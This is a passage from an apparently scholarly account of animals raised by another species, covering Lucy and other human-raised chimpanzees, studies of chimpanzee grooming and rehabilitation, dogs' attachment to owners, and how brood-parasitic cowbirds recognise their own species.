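### Lucy at home

Lucy was born in 1964 at a chimpanzee farm in Florida owned by two carnival performers. According to Radiolab's *Lucy* (2010), which draws on Maurice Temerlin's memoir, Jane Temerlin sedated the mother with a drugged Coca-Cola and flew home with the two-day-old baby in a bassinet. At about a year old, Lucy ate at the table with cutlery. Roger Fouts, who had worked with Washoe, began teaching her signs when she was four or five. She called watermelon "candy drink" and, after biting into an old radish, "cry hurt food". She made tea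 for visitors. When Jane was ill or upset, Lucy brought her food or put an arm around her.

As Lucy matured, she seemed sexually interested in men. After seeing her masturbate in the living room, Temerlin bought a copy of *Playgirl* and found that she masturbated over the pictures of naked men. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, then a student who helped with Lucy, was present when Lucy first met an adult male chimpanzee. He sat holding out his hand to her, but she was frightened and tried to move away. Savage-Rumbaugh felt that Lucy was stranded between humans and other animals.

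Neither episode was a choice test. Temerlin did not offer Lucy pictures of male chimpanzees, and she had started masturbating before he bought the magazine. Savage-Rumbaugh saw fear in Lucy, not the indifference to chimpanzees that people often attribute to her, and a large, unfamiliar male might frighten any young female who had never met one. There are parallels in other apes, however. Vonk and Vedder, who studied the solitary chimpanzee Joe, cite a 1994 report that gibbons raised by humans and kept from their own kind early in life were more likely to masturbate when people were present.

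By age ten or eleven, Lucy was wrecking the house and leaping on guests, and the Temerlins had built a barred, padded section for her. They spent a year looking at zoos, laboratories and retirement homes for chimpanzees, found them all too much like cages, and decided to release her.

### Lucy in the Gambia

In September 1977 the Temerlins took Lucy and a companion chimpanzee, Marianne, to a nature reserve in the Gambia. Janis Carter, a graduate student who had cleaned Lucy's cage, went too and planned to stay three weeks. According to Radiolab's *Lucy, the epilogue* (2010), Lucy lost hair, caught skin infections and stopped eating properly. More than a year later Carter moved her and other formerly captive chimpanzees to an island in the Gambia River.

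Carter walked the chimpanzees around the island and showed them which fruits and leaves to eat, but they were more interested in her cooking and her toothbrush. To keep them away from her things, she had British soldiers fly in a metal cage, and she lived in it. After about a year most of the chimpanzees gave up on her and went off to forage. Lucy stayed by the cage, signing for Carter to come out, and signed "hurt" when Carter refused. Carter ate ants and sticky fig latex to set an example, but Lucy turned her head away.

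Carter thought Lucy considered herself different from the other chimpanzees, but attachment to Carter alone would have produced the same behavior. Carter also had to throw some of her own food to Lucy to keep her from starving, which may have rewarded Lucy for staying.

After years of this, Carter and Lucy fell asleep on the ground one evening, and when Carter woke, Lucy was holding her hand and offering her a leaf. Carter offered it back and Lucy ate it. After that, Lucy began to forage and to go off with the others.

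Carter later left the island for at least a year. When she returned, she brought Lucy's mirror, some books and drawing things. Lucy looked at them, signed to herself in the mirror and held Carter tightly. Then the other chimpanzees moved off, and Lucy followed them without looking back. She was still attached to Carter, but she would now leave her to follow other chimpanzees, which she had refused to do a few years earlier.

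Stella Brewer, who founded the rehabilitation project, wrote in a letter in Animal People's *Did poachers really kill Lucy, the sign language chimp?* (2006) that Lucy was never truly rehabilitated, remained underweight and had no young, although chimpanzees normally first give birth at about 13. Brewer had wanted Lucy to retire to an island with a few companions, human food, magazines and toys, and blamed Carter for putting her through the process for so long. Carter had spent years on the rehabilitation, so neither woman was a neutral witness.

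Lucy's lack of offspring is weak evidence that she did not want chimpanzee mates, since an underweight female may not conceive. Marianne, presumably the chimpanzee who travelled with Lucy, had the first baby in the island group in early 1987, according to *Lily, Pita and Poolilyla*. So the move to Africa did not in itself prevent breeding.

Lucy disappeared in September 1987, and the cause of her death is unknown. The usual story is that poachers killed her because she trusted people and walked up to them, but accounts of her remains conflict. Carter told Radiolab that Lucy's skull, hands and feet lay apart from the rest of the skeleton, and that there was no skin or hair. She supposed that Lucy had surprised a fisherman and he had shot her, but the only reason she gave was that she had no other explanation. Brewer replied that a member of staff had found widely scattered bones some weeks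 after Lucy vanished, and that damp heat, wild pigs and hyenas would account for the missing skin and small bones. The writer Dale Peterson, who interviewed both women, described an intact skeleton without hands or feet. None of these accounts includes evidence of a gunshot, so they do not establish that Lucy died because she trusted people.

Jane Temerlin later said in a recording, "I wouldn't take a chimp from a chimpanzee mother again" (quoted in The Daily Beast, *The Tragedy and Urgent Warning Behind HBO Max’s Lucy the Human Chimp*).

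### Nim and Washoe

Nim Chimpsky went back to chimpanzees in the same month as Lucy, but he was not yet four. He was born in 1973 at the primate institute in Oklahoma where Washoe lived. When he was about two weeks old, the psychologist Herbert Terrace placed him with a family in New York to find out whether an ape raised with people could learn to form sentences. A series of teachers and caretakers looked after him until Terrace ended the project and returned him to Oklahoma. By most accounts he was frightened at first and then made friends with other young chimpanzees.

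Nim's later life depended more on his owners than on his upbringing. The institute sold him to a medical laboratory in 1982, and after a public outcry a charity moved him to a ranch in Texas. He had no chimpanzee company there at first and improved when the ranch found him a companion, Sally. He died in 2000.

Washoe, who had joined the Oklahoma chimpanzees at five, later mated and conceived at least twice, which Lucy apparently never did. Both infants died, the second in early 1979 at about two months old, and Fouts then brought her Loulis to adopt. Despite her childhood among people, she became a capable mother to him.

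Nim and Washoe returned younger than Lucy and did better, but three animals are too few to show that age was the reason. Their task was also easier, because keepers fed them while they got used to other chimpanzees, whereas Lucy had to learn to find her own food at the same time.

### Grooming and sex in larger samples

The psychologists Charles Rogers and Richard Davenport reported in 1969 that chimpanzees raised in isolation, unlike isolated rhesus monkeys, could later mate successfully if their partner was experienced. They suggested that close involvement with people might harm a chimpanzee's sexual development more than isolation did. If so, Lucy's and Joe's interest in humans resulted from human company itself. But as adolescents, isolated chimpanzees avoided company, seldom played or copulated, and did not groom, and little that researchers tried changed this.

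Chimpanzees use grooming to make and keep social bonds. Freeman and Ross (2014), in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, recorded grooming in 60 chimpanzees, 36 of them former pets or performers, at nine zoos and sanctuaries. They scored each day of an animal's first four years as 1 if it had only chimpanzee company, 0 if only human company, and about 0.5 if both. They then sorted the animals into three groups and compared how the adults spent their time.

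| Company in first four years | Number | Grooming others (% of time) | Being groomed (% of time) | Sexual contact (% of time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| People and chimpanzees | 32 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Mostly chimpanzees | 21 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 0.54 |

Early company accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in how much the animals groomed others and about 15 per cent of the variation in sexual contact, as calculated from the published figures. The grooming effect is large, with the mostly human-raised animals grooming about 1.2 standard deviations less than the mostly chimpanzee-raised ones. The result for sexual contact is less certain because it rests on six animals and only just met the researchers' own threshold for significance.

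Not every chimpanzee that had little contact with other chimpanzees early in life groomed or mated less, and play did not differ reliably between the groups. Some of the difference in grooming may also be due to the animals' current companions. The zoo-born chimpanzees had always lived in the group they were born into, with relatives to groom, whereas former pets usually live with animals they met as adolescents or adults. Freeman and Ross could not adjust for kinship.

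Crailsheim, Stüger and colleagues (2020) found similar results in *Early life experience and alterations of group composition shape the social grooming*, which followed 18 former pet and entertainment chimpanzees for 12 years at Fundació MONA, a Spanish sanctuary. Animals that had lived mostly without other chimpanzees in their first five years spent less time grooming than those that had lived mostly with them, by 0.8 percentage points per group mate. Wild-born animals groomed less than captive-born ones by a larger margin, 1.4 points. Poachers usually catch infants by killing their mothers, so the capture itself may have done lasting damage. One wild-born male, Tico, groomed another chimpanzee in only one of his 11 observation periods.

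### People, mothers and playmates

Freeman and Ross's scale cannot show whether human company itself does harm, because an infant that spends more time with people automatically gets a lower score for chimpanzee company. To separate the effect of human company from the effect of missing chimpanzee company, researchers need to study chimpanzees that lost their mothers but were not raised in human homes.

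Kalcher-Sommersguter, Preuschoft and colleagues (2015), in *Early maternal loss affects social integration of chimpanzees throughout their lifetime*, compared 41 chimpanzees with four histories. Sixteen had grown up with their mothers in Dutch zoos. Seven were orphans who had been captured in the wild at about a year and a half old, brought to the same zoos, and raised with other young chimpanzees. The other 18 had spent decades alone in laboratory cages, ten from the age of about one and eight from about four and a half, before keepers put them into groups.

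The zoo orphans groomed less than the mother-reared animals, although some had lived in stable groups for more than 40 years. When each of the 16 mother-reared chimpanzees is compared with each of the seven orphans, the mother-reared one groomed more in about 92 per cent of pairs. Records of orphans at one of the zoos some 30 years earlier, when they were in their prime, showed the same deficit, so old age is unlikely to be the explanation. Of the ten laboratory animals isolated earliest, only two groomed at all, even in their second year of group life, while those isolated later did better.

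A chimpanzee can end up grooming little even if it was never raised as a human child. Losing its mother early seems to be enough, at least if it was also captured. Tolerance of others nearby recovered more easily. The laboratory animals let few companions within arm's reach in their first year together, but by the second year many no longer differed clearly from the zoo animals.

Chimpanzees at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia, show that even the loss of grooming may not be permanent. *Early Trauma Leaves No Social Signature in Sanctuary-Housed Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (van Leeuwen, Bruinstroop and Haun, 2022) compared 42 wild-born orphans with 36 chimpanzees raised there by their mothers. In about 3,000 short videos, the two groups were indistinguishable in party size, in how often they sat close to others and in grooming. The Zambian orphans were about three years old on average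 when they arrived, so many had probably spent longer with their mothers than the zoo orphans had. They also live in forested enclosures of up to 190 acres, in groups where they have been allowed to breed. Either difference could explain the better outcome. Victoria Wobber and Brian Hare (2011) also found little difference in stress hormones and abnormal behaviour between orphaned and mother-reared apes, including bonobos, in African sanctuaries.

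Abnormal behaviour seems to depend more on isolation than on human company. In *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation*, Chen, Pipolo and colleagues (2024) watched ten chimpanzees at the Spanish sanctuary for 116 hours. Three accounted for about four-fifths of the abnormal behaviour, such as poking themselves with sticks, and all three had lived alone until their rescue at 18, 24 and 29. Tom and Marco had also worked for people into adulthood, until 26 and 17, but had lived with other chimpanzees, and they behaved abnormally in under 0.5% of observations. Nico, who had lived alone but reached the sanctuary at three, behaved abnormally just as rarely.

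The timing of disruption may also matter. In a 1993 study that Vonk and Vedder review, human-raised chimpanzees showed no more abnormal social behaviour than mother-raised ones, but animals sent to another institution before the age of three showed more abnormal behaviour.

These studies suggest that poor grooming and abnormal behaviour come mainly from losing a mother and living without other chimpanzees. The best evidence that human company itself has an effect is sexual interest in people, but it comes from a few animals, like Lucy and Joe, that had also lacked chimpanzee company. A similar effect in apes is plausible because the Kendrick sheep and goats grew up among both species and still courted their foster mother's species. Testing it would require chimpanzees that had grown up with both a human family and a normal chimpanzee group.

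### Bringing chimpanzees together

Keepers use the term "resocialization" for getting human-raised apes used to group life. They usually begin by putting the newcomer next to one or two residents, so that they can see each other and then touch through mesh. If all goes well, they open the door for short, supervised meetings, add more residents a few at a time, and leave the whole group together overnight only at the end. A tolerant female or a youngster is a safer first companion than an adult male, who may attack a stranger.

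Integrating an ape into a group can take years. At the Spanish sanctuary, keepers were trying to integrate Tom into one group in 2012, and two females, Coco and Bea, joined the process that year. The keepers were still working on the integration between 2013 and 2015. In 2017 they merged the newcomers with the older residents and moved two residents to the other group. Crailsheim and colleagues found that whenever a group's membership changed, its members concentrated their grooming on fewer partners, then spread it more evenly once the group had settled.

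American research centres usually started earlier. When a mother could not care for her infant, staff raised it in a nursery with other infants its age and moved it into a larger mixed group at about age three, according to *Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees*. Staff at Chimfunshi kept new arrivals with people only briefly before adding them to a group. Once a group was stable, they moved it to the forest and started another for the next arrivals.

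The best-supported predictors of success are early contact with other chimpanzees, losing the mother later, and a stable group afterwards. The effect of age at rescue is less clear. Older age at rescue was associated with more abnormal behaviour in Chen and colleagues' isolated animals, but Crailsheim and colleagues found that age at rescue did not predict grooming. *Behavioural Development of Three Former Pet Chimpanzees a Decade after Arrival* compares three chimpanzees' behaviour as pets with their behaviour some 16 years later, after a decade in a group. Their behaviour had changed substantially, but not in the same way in all three.

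Release is harder, because the animals must also learn to feed themselves. *Return to Nature* describes Brewer's first attempt, in Senegal in the 1970s. Three of four chimpanzees adapted with the help of Tina, who already had some experience, but the fourth, William, would not leave Brewer's side, and she took him back. Brewer later judged that trying to join released animals to a wild community had been almost certain to fail. Islands avoid that problem, and by the time of Smithsonian's *35 Who Made a Difference*, the Gambian island project had more than 60 chimpanzees in four groups. A project in the Republic of Congo released 37 wild-born orphans on the mainland from 1996, and most survived. Wild males attacked some of the released males, but released females mixed more successfully with wild groups.

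### Travis, and the limits of affection

Most people who raise chimpanzees at home give them up around adolescence, when the animals become too strong and wilful to control. Sandra Herold, of Stamford, Connecticut, kept her chimpanzee, Travis, who had lived with her since infancy. He ate at her table, slept in her bed and had appeared in television commercials. In February 2009, when Travis was 13, Herold's friend Charla Nash came to help get him back indoors. Travis knew Nash, but he attacked her, blinding her and destroying both her hands and much of her face. Herold stabbed him with a kitchen knife to stop him, and a police officer later shot and killed him.

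Nobody knows what provoked him, and the possible causes can't be tested now. Nash had changed her hairstyle and was holding one of his toys. Herold told police that she had given him tea containing the sedative Xanax. She later denied it, but tests found the drug in his body.

Affection does not stop an animal from developing the adult behaviour of its species. Kendrick's fostered sheep and goats took on some habits of the other species, but their aggression did not change. Adult male chimpanzees threaten and hit their companions, often to gain rank, and a human companion is far easier to injure than another chimpanzee. Maurice Temerlin thought Lucy was five to seven times as strong as he was. Later measurements put chimpanzees at about one and a half times the strength of people of the same weight, but their large canine teeth add to the danger.

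An ape may attack people because it treats them as part of its group. At Gombe in Tanzania, a wild adolescent chimpanzee called Goblin repeatedly hit and shoved the researcher Barbara Smuts. He was then rising in rank by intimidating one female after another, and he left Smuts alone after she punched him in the face. On the Gambian island in 1985, a young male called Dash, whom Carter had taught to find food and recognise crocodiles, dragged her a long way. She escaped into the river and concluded that he had displaced her as leader. A male might attack a higher-ranking chimpanzee in much the same way, so the attack does not show that Dash saw Carter as an outsider.

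That explanation fits Dash better than Travis, who attacked a visitor rather than the person he lived with. His bond with Herold may never have extended to Nash, just as hand-raised wolves that trust their handlers can remain wary of strangers. Freeman and Ross found no sign that chimpanzees raised among people were more aggressive towards other chimpanzees, but they saw so little fighting that they could easily have missed a difference. There is no reliable figure for how often home-raised chimpanzees attack people. Because most owners give their chimpanzees up before adulthood, the number of attacks in homes would understate the danger of keeping one for life.

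## Whether dogs take humans for parents or for fellow dogs, since 1998

Three accounts of how dogs see people predict different behaviour. Owners and trainers have often said that a dog growling over its food bowl takes the household for its pack and is competing for rank, which is also how one might explain Goblin's attacks on Smuts. The psychologists who began testing dogs with their owners in the 1990s instead compared the pair to a small child and its mother. A dog might also know that people are not dogs and treat them in a way that copies neither relationship.

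| If dogs treat people as | In a frightening place, a dog should | In play and at meals, a dog should |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Seek out its own person, calm down and explore from there, with less help from another adult dog | Rely on the person to provide, and give nothing back |
| Members of its pack | Get the same comfort from a familiar dog as from a familiar person | Compete with people as it does with dogs |
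| A separate kind | Go to people and to dogs for different things | Follow different rules with each species |

A dog's bond with its owner could work like a child's bond with its mother even if the dog doesn't take the owner for its mother or for another dog, so the first and last rows can both be true. Evidence that dogs tell the two species apart and treat them differently would count most against the pack view.

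### Owners in the Strange Situation

József Topál and colleagues in Budapest first adapted Ainsworth's test for dogs in *Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (1998). They watched 51 adult dogs in an unfamiliar room while the owner and a stranger came and went. The dogs played and explored more with the owner present than with the stranger, and after separations they mainly sought contact with their owners. Sex, age, breed and living conditions had no effect on most measures. Topál's team used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many related measurements, and found three: anxiety, acceptance and attachment. They sorted the dogs into five classes and compared these with Ainsworth's secure and insecure babies.

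Other groups got similar results. Prato-Previde, Custance and colleagues (2003), in *Is the dog-human relationship an attachment bond?*, followed the infant procedure with 38 pairs and recorded more kinds of behaviour, including the loss of playfulness during separation. Mariti and Gazzano (2013), in *Owners as a secure base for their dogs*, studied 40 pairs and again found more play and exploration when the owner was present.

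These experiments shared a weakness. The dog usually enters the room with its owner and is left with the stranger later. Dogs lose interest in a new room within minutes, so even a dog that didn't care who was there would explore more with its owner, because the owner came first.

Custance and Palmer (2008), in *A counterbalanced version of Ainsworth's Strange Situation Procedure reveals secure-base effects*, reversed the order for some of their 38 pairs, so that the dog entered with the stranger. The dogs still explored and played more with their owners. Rehn, McGowan and Keeling (2013), in *Evaluating the Strange Situation Procedure (SSP) to Assess the Bond*, kept the usual order but changed the people. Twelve laboratory beagles took the test once with a stranger and a woman who had worked with them for nearly two years, and once with two strangers. They explored in about 18 per cent of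 observations with the familiar woman and 8 per cent with the stranger, which looks like a secure-base effect. But in the test with two strangers, they also explored more with the first than with the second, and no less with the first than with the familiar woman.

The two results are compatible. Rehn and colleagues showed that exploration is unreliable evidence when the order of episodes is fixed, while Custance and Palmer found that the owner had an effect when the order varied. The beagles lived in kennels, and their bond with a research worker may have been weaker than a pet's with its owner. Even so, they made more contact with the familiar woman than with any of the strangers. The infant test also gives the most weight to reunions, so this contact is better evidence of attachment than exploration was.

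Familiarity is harder to rule out, because an owner is both the dog's possible attachment figure and the only person it knows in the room. Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001), in *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, tested how much acquaintance a dog needs. A person handled each of 40 shelter dogs in three ten-minute sessions, then played the owner in the test. Another 20 dogs met strangers in both roles, which controlled for order. Half an hour of contact was enough to make the handled dogs prefer their handler. Either shelter dogs, deprived of human company, form attachments very fast, or the test measures liking for anyone who has recently been kind. Babies form attachments over months, so the second reading deserves some weight. However, Lenkei and colleagues cited evidence against it, that dogs under stress prefer their owner to another familiar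 person.

Two later experiments used a task instead of an empty room. Lisa Horn and colleagues, in *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs* (2013), gave dogs an apparatus with food inside. The dogs worked at it longer when their owner was present, even if the owner sat silent, but an unfamiliar person did not have the same effect. *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs* (2021) reports the same owner effect in dogs adopted from shelters, which also gained no security from strangers. So a dog that takes to a handler in half an hour does not treat every human as a secure base.

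Solomon, Beetz and colleagues (2018) took the comparison with infants furthest in *Attachment security in companion dogs*, adapting Ainsworth's infant categories for 59 dogs. They classed 61 per cent as secure, close to the figure for toddlers. Dogs were more often secure if their owners had responded more sensitively when a stranger threatened the dog, as babies are with more sensitive mothers. Calmer dogs were also more often secure, whereas temperament has little effect on a baby's category, so some of what the study measured may have been excitability.

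### A person or a kennel mate

Tuber, Hennessy and colleagues (1996), in *Behavioral and Glucocorticoid Responses of Adult Domestic Dogs (Canis familiaris) to Companionship*, compared how well a human caretaker and a long-standing kennel mate comforted a dog. If dogs took humans for fellow dogs, the kennel mate should have been just as good a comfort. Removing one dog for four hours did not change the other's behaviour or stress hormone levels. In an unfamiliar place, a dog became more active and its hormone levels rose, as much with its kennel mate there as when it was alone. Neither rose when its caretaker was there. The dogs also stayed closer to the caretaker, and sought more attention from the caretaker than from the kennel mate.

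This is the clearest result against a simple pack view, but the comparison was uneven because the caretaker was calm, while the kennel mate was also in a strange place and may have been just as frightened. Kennel mates can also matter more than Tuber and colleagues found. In *The effect of conspecific removal on the behaviour and physiology*, Walker, Waran and Phillips (2014) separated pairs of shelter dogs and saw their behaviour change. Secretory IgA, an antibody, rose by about a fifth, which they took as a possible sign of stress, but the stress hormone cortisol did not change.

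Chiara Mariti's group in Pisa ran attachment tests with dogs in the owner's role. *Intraspecific attachment in adult domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Mariti, Sighieri and Gazzano, 2014) reports that 22 dogs were less distressed with a dog from their own household than alone. A woman they had never met also calmed them, and they sought more contact with her than with their companion. *Intraspecific relationships in adult domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2017), from the same group, reports that dogs had a stronger bond with their mother than with an unrelated older female. *Adult domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are more strongly bonded to owners* (Mariti, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) concludes that dogs were more attached to their owners than to their mothers. But the owner was absent throughout the tests with the mother, so the dogs may have been protesting both absences.

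Researchers gave dogs the same secure-base test with a person and with a dog from the same home. Most dogs' bonds with the person met the criteria for an infant's attachment, but most of their bonds with the other dog did not. The researchers thought bonds between household dogs looked more like those between siblings.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Pet dogs’ relationships vary rather individually than according to partner’s species* (Cimarelli, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2019). Cimarelli and colleagues suspected that the design of the infant test predetermines its result, so they observed dogs in everyday situations instead: exploring a new place, losing and regaining a partner, and meeting an odd object. They tested 70 dogs with a dog from the same household and 29 with their owner. Dogs looked to their owners for guidance more than to other dogs, but they were not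 generally calmer or more affectionate with owners. Of the 29 dogs tested with their owner, Cimarelli and colleagues classed 19 as tense and ten as close. Of the 70 tested with another dog, 22 behaved like friends, and these were as affectionate as the dogs that were close to their owners.

When a masked stranger then advanced on each pair, the dog's reaction depended on the kind of relationship, not on the partner's species. Cimarelli and colleagues conclude that dogs form similar bonds with other dogs and with humans. But the owner had to stand outside the enclosure while the two dogs were together, so a dog could have drawn comfort from its owner in both conditions. The researchers found that dogs that looked at or approached the owner behaved no differently from the others, but the owner's presence may also have reassured dogs that did neither.

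### Child or friend

Some researchers who accept that dogs are attached to their owners do not think "parent" describes the relationship. Savalli and Mariti (2020), in *Would the Dog Be a Person's Child or Best Friend?*, point out that an adult dog can survive without an owner, as strays do, and that dogs and owners support each other, since people turn to their dogs for comfort and some dogs try to help a distressed owner. They propose combining the theories of infant attachment and adult friendship.

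D'Aniello, Scandurra and colleagues found in *Is this love?* (2021) that male and female dogs behaved differently in the Strange Situation. They took this to suggest a bond like those between adult humans, in which sex matters more than it does in infancy. Topál's team had found no effect of sex on most of their measures, so the finding needs to be replicated. Dogs also bond with people who could hardly be their parents. In *Considering Family Dog Attachment Bonds* (2020), some dogs were securely attached to a child in the household, though more were securely attached to an adult.

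*Domestication and exposure to human social stimuli are not sufficient to trigger attachment to humans* (2024) compared dogs with pigs kept as pets at home, and found attachment to humans only in the dogs. Something in dogs' history seems to matter, perhaps selection for dependence on people or for working with them. Pigs may also express a bond in ways that a test designed for babies and adapted for dogs would miss.

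A newer comparison, *Similarities and differences between dog–human and human–human relationships* (2025), used a questionnaire rather than attachment theory. Psychologists use the questionnaire to study relationships with friends and relatives, including companionship, conflict and who holds the power. It describes the relationship as owners see it, so it cannot show how dogs see their owners.

### Where the pack idea came from

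In 1947 the Swiss zoologist Rudolf Schenkel described wolves at Basel Zoo as competing for the top rank within their own sex. The American biologist David Mech spread the term "alpha" in *The Wolf* (1970), and trainers applied it to dogs. They reasoned that a dog is a tame wolf, a family is its pack, and a dog that pulls on its lead or guards a toy is trying to become the leader. They therefore told owners to win at tug-of-war, eat before the dog and, in some manuals, roll a disobedient dog on its back and hold it there.

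Mech himself later rejected the model. After years of watching wild wolves in the Canadian Arctic, he wrote in 1999 that a typical pack is a breeding pair with their young, and that calling the pair "alphas" is no more informative than calling human parents "alphas". Captive packs had often consisted of unrelated adults that could not leave. His correction also brings the pack and parent views closer together, because the leader of a natural pack is usually a parent. The two views still differ on whether the dog takes its leader for a member of its own species.

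John Bradshaw and colleagues (2009) added that dogs are not simply tame wolves. Feral dogs often live in loose groups without a wolf family's structure, and Bradshaw and colleagues argued that much of what owners call dominance is a dog learning from individual encounters how to get what it wants, such as a place on the sofa. The Dutch ethologist Matthijs Schilder and colleagues replied in 2014 that dogs living together do form rank relationships, which they signal by lowering their posture. Both sides can be right, since a dog could have a rank among dogs without competing for one among people.

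In 2002 Nicola Rooney and Bradshaw had 14 golden retrievers play tug-of-war with a person 40 times, letting each dog win half the games. Winning did not make the dogs more dominant, and they were more attentive to commands after playing, whether they had won or lost. In 2009 Meghan Herron and colleagues asked 140 owners of dogs with behaviour problems what they had tried. Almost a third of those who had rolled the dog on its back said it had responded aggressively. That is a reason not to do it, but weak evidence about how the dog sees rank, because a dog might bite out of either fear or rivalry.

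### Telling people from dogs

Dogs vary in size and shape more than any other mammal species, so recognising another dog by sight takes some skill. In 2013 Dominique Autier-Dérian and colleagues in France trained nine pet dogs to choose one of two pictures on computer screens for food. They then showed the dogs pairs of pictures of heads, one of a dog of some breed or cross and one of another mammal, sometimes a human. All nine grouped the dog pictures together, and did so again when the experimenters reversed which category earned the food.

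The experiment shows that dogs can sort by species from the head alone when rewarded for it. It does not show that they do so in daily life, although smell would make that easier. No one gave a dog its own photograph, as the Hayeses did with Viki.

Nóra Bunford and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 20 dogs and 30 people, without training them in categories, as they watched short videos of human and dog heads from the front and from the back. In the dogs, part of the visual cortex responded more to dogs than to humans, and no region responded more to faces than to backs of heads. In people, much of the visual cortex was more sensitive to whether a face was visible than to the species. A dog's brain therefore distinguishes dogs from people even when the dog has no need to tell them apart, though the stronger response may mean only that dogs find other dogs more interesting to look at.

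Gregory Berns and colleagues (2015) had 12 dogs in a brain scanner smell the scents of a familiar person, a strange person, a familiar dog, a strange dog and themselves. The caudate, a brain region that responds when an animal expects something good, reacted most to the familiar person. A dog can therefore recognize its own species and still prefer a human.

Dogs also play differently with people than with other dogs. Rooney, Bradshaw and Robinson (2000) found that dogs living with other dogs were no less keen to play with their owners, which suggests that one kind of partner does not substitute for the other. In games with a toy, Labradors competed harder and held on to it longer against another dog, while with a person they more often gave it up or brought it back. Owners reward dogs for returning things, so training may account for some of this.

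Mylène Quervel-Chaumette and colleagues taught pet dogs to pull a tray that delivered food to a partner but not to themselves. In a 2015 study, the dogs pulled more often for a dog they lived with than for an unfamiliar dog. In a 2016 study with human partners, dogs did not pull more often for their owner than for a stranger. If dogs take their owners for parents, this is expected, since infants don't feed their mothers, but the dogs may also have had no reason to think their owners were short of food.

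Greeting is the most ambiguous behavior. Many dogs lick a returning owner's face, as wolf cubs lick the mouths of adults that bring food. But grown dogs also lick the muzzles of other grown dogs, so a dog that licks its owner may be treating them as a parent or a high-ranking companion, or may just have a habit that people encourage.

### Puppies among sheep and kittens

Dogs will also live by choice with species other than humans. Riding through Uruguay in 1833, Charles Darwin saw dogs guarding large flocks of sheep miles from any house or man. He learned that herders took the puppy from its mother very young, had a ewe suckle it several times a day, gave it a nest of wool in the pen and kept it away from other dogs and from children. The grown dog stayed with the flock and defended it. Darwin thought it regarded the sheep as its fellows, much as other dogs were thought to regard their masters,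 which is the pack view applied to sheep.

Modern herders rely on the same early learning, usually in a milder form. From the late 1970s the American biologists Ray and Lorna Coppinger placed hundreds of puppies from European and Turkish guarding breeds on farms in the United States. The puppies joined the livestock at around two months old, when puppies accept new companions most easily. Navajo herders get good guards from mongrels that grow up in the sheep pen, so breed is not essential. As adults, such dogs rest and travel with the flock, although food and fences also keep them there.

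Michael Fox (1969) raised four Chihuahua puppies, each in a litter of kittens, from about three and a half weeks to 16 weeks of age. They then preferred the company of cats to that of other puppies. Ordinary puppies reacted to a mirror as though to another dog, but these took little notice of it. A puppy that has never met another puppy has no reason to be excited by its reflection, so this does not show that they no longer knew they were dogs. After about two weeks with other dogs, their behaviour became largely normal.

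Fox's puppies were too young to show whom they would court. Livestock-guarding dogs provide better evidence, and they evidently still mate with dogs. Farmers often neuter them because unneutered males leave the flock to look for bitches in heat. Working females also produce litters. In Georgia, in the Caucasus, Natia Kopaliani and colleagues (2014) found wolf ancestry in more than a tenth of the dogs they sampled, most of them livestock guards. Guarding dogs can therefore prefer the company of sheep and still mate within the dog family, whereas Kendrick's rams courted the species that had raised them.

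Part of the reason may be that most guarding puppies spend their first weeks with their mother and littermates, so they know dogs before they know sheep. Darwin's Uruguayan dogs did not, so they would have been a better test, but the herders usually castrated them. Litters are also incomplete evidence of mating preference, because a dog's attempts to mate with sheep would produce none. Nobody seems to have given a dog raised among sheep a choice of mates between its own species and its foster species, as Immelmann did with his finches.

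## Birds raised by another species that still find their own, since 2001

About one per cent of bird species are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts. The hosts hatch the eggs and feed the chicks. The chicks are all cross-fostered naturally, yet most of them mate with their own species as adults.

Immelmann's male finches courted the species that had fed them as nestlings. If brown-headed cowbirds, a common brood parasite in North America, did the same, those raised by phoebes would court phoebes, those raised by song sparrows would court song sparrows, and the population would leave no descendants.

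Biologists long assumed that brood parasites recognise their own species innately. In *First contact* (2002), Mark Hauber, then a biologist at Cornell University, gives this some support by citing evidence that cowbirds can choose other cowbirds as companions and mates even if they met none when young. But a cowbird's companions also affect which birds it courts, which would not happen if its picture of its own species were inborn and fixed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways a bird could start with something unlearned and learn the rest from the right teacher.

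### The chatter call as a password

Hauber, Russo and Sherman (2001), in *A password for species recognition in a brood-parasitic bird*, proposed that a young cowbird needs to recognise only one signal, a "password", without learning it. When it hears the password, it starts to learn other features of the bird that gave it, such as its plumage and song. They suggested that the password was the cowbird's chatter call, which females give all year round and males give occasionally. The call sounds the same across the species' range, and cowbirds produce it even if they have never met another cowbird.

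Researchers played recordings of cowbird chatter and other birds' sounds to cowbirds of different ages. Six-day-old nestlings begged more often to chatter. Two-month-old captive fledglings approached it faster than the calls of other species, and wild fledglings and adults approached it more often than control sounds. The nestling result matters most because wild adults have had plenty of time to learn what a cowbird sounds like.

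*Preferential Begging Responses of Shiny Cowbirds to the Conspecific Chatter Call* (2022) describes how biologists in Argentina repeated the nestling test on a close relative, the shiny cowbird, which lays in the nests of more than 250 species. They took each six-day-old chick from its nest, fed it until it was full, waited 40 minutes and played it three one-minute recordings in random order: cowbird chatter, the calls of its host species, and the calls of a finch that is not a host. They counted a chick as begging if it opened its beak.

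| Chicks | Number | Begged to chatter | Begged to host calls | Begged to finch calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbirds raised by mockingbirds | 42 | 76% | 7% | 0% |
| Cowbirds raised by wrens | 26 | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| Wrens | 23 | 17% | 48% | 0% |
| Mockingbirds | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the two groups of cowbirds probably comes from how their hosts feed them. Wrens call when they arrive with food, so a chick in a wren's nest can learn to beg at the sound, while mockingbirds arrive silently. Chicks raised by either host begged when they heard chatter. Some might have heard it before the test, since cowbirds lay in 70 to 80 per cent of the mockingbird nests in the area. But cowbirds do not normally feed their young, so the chicks are unlikely to have learned to beg to it.

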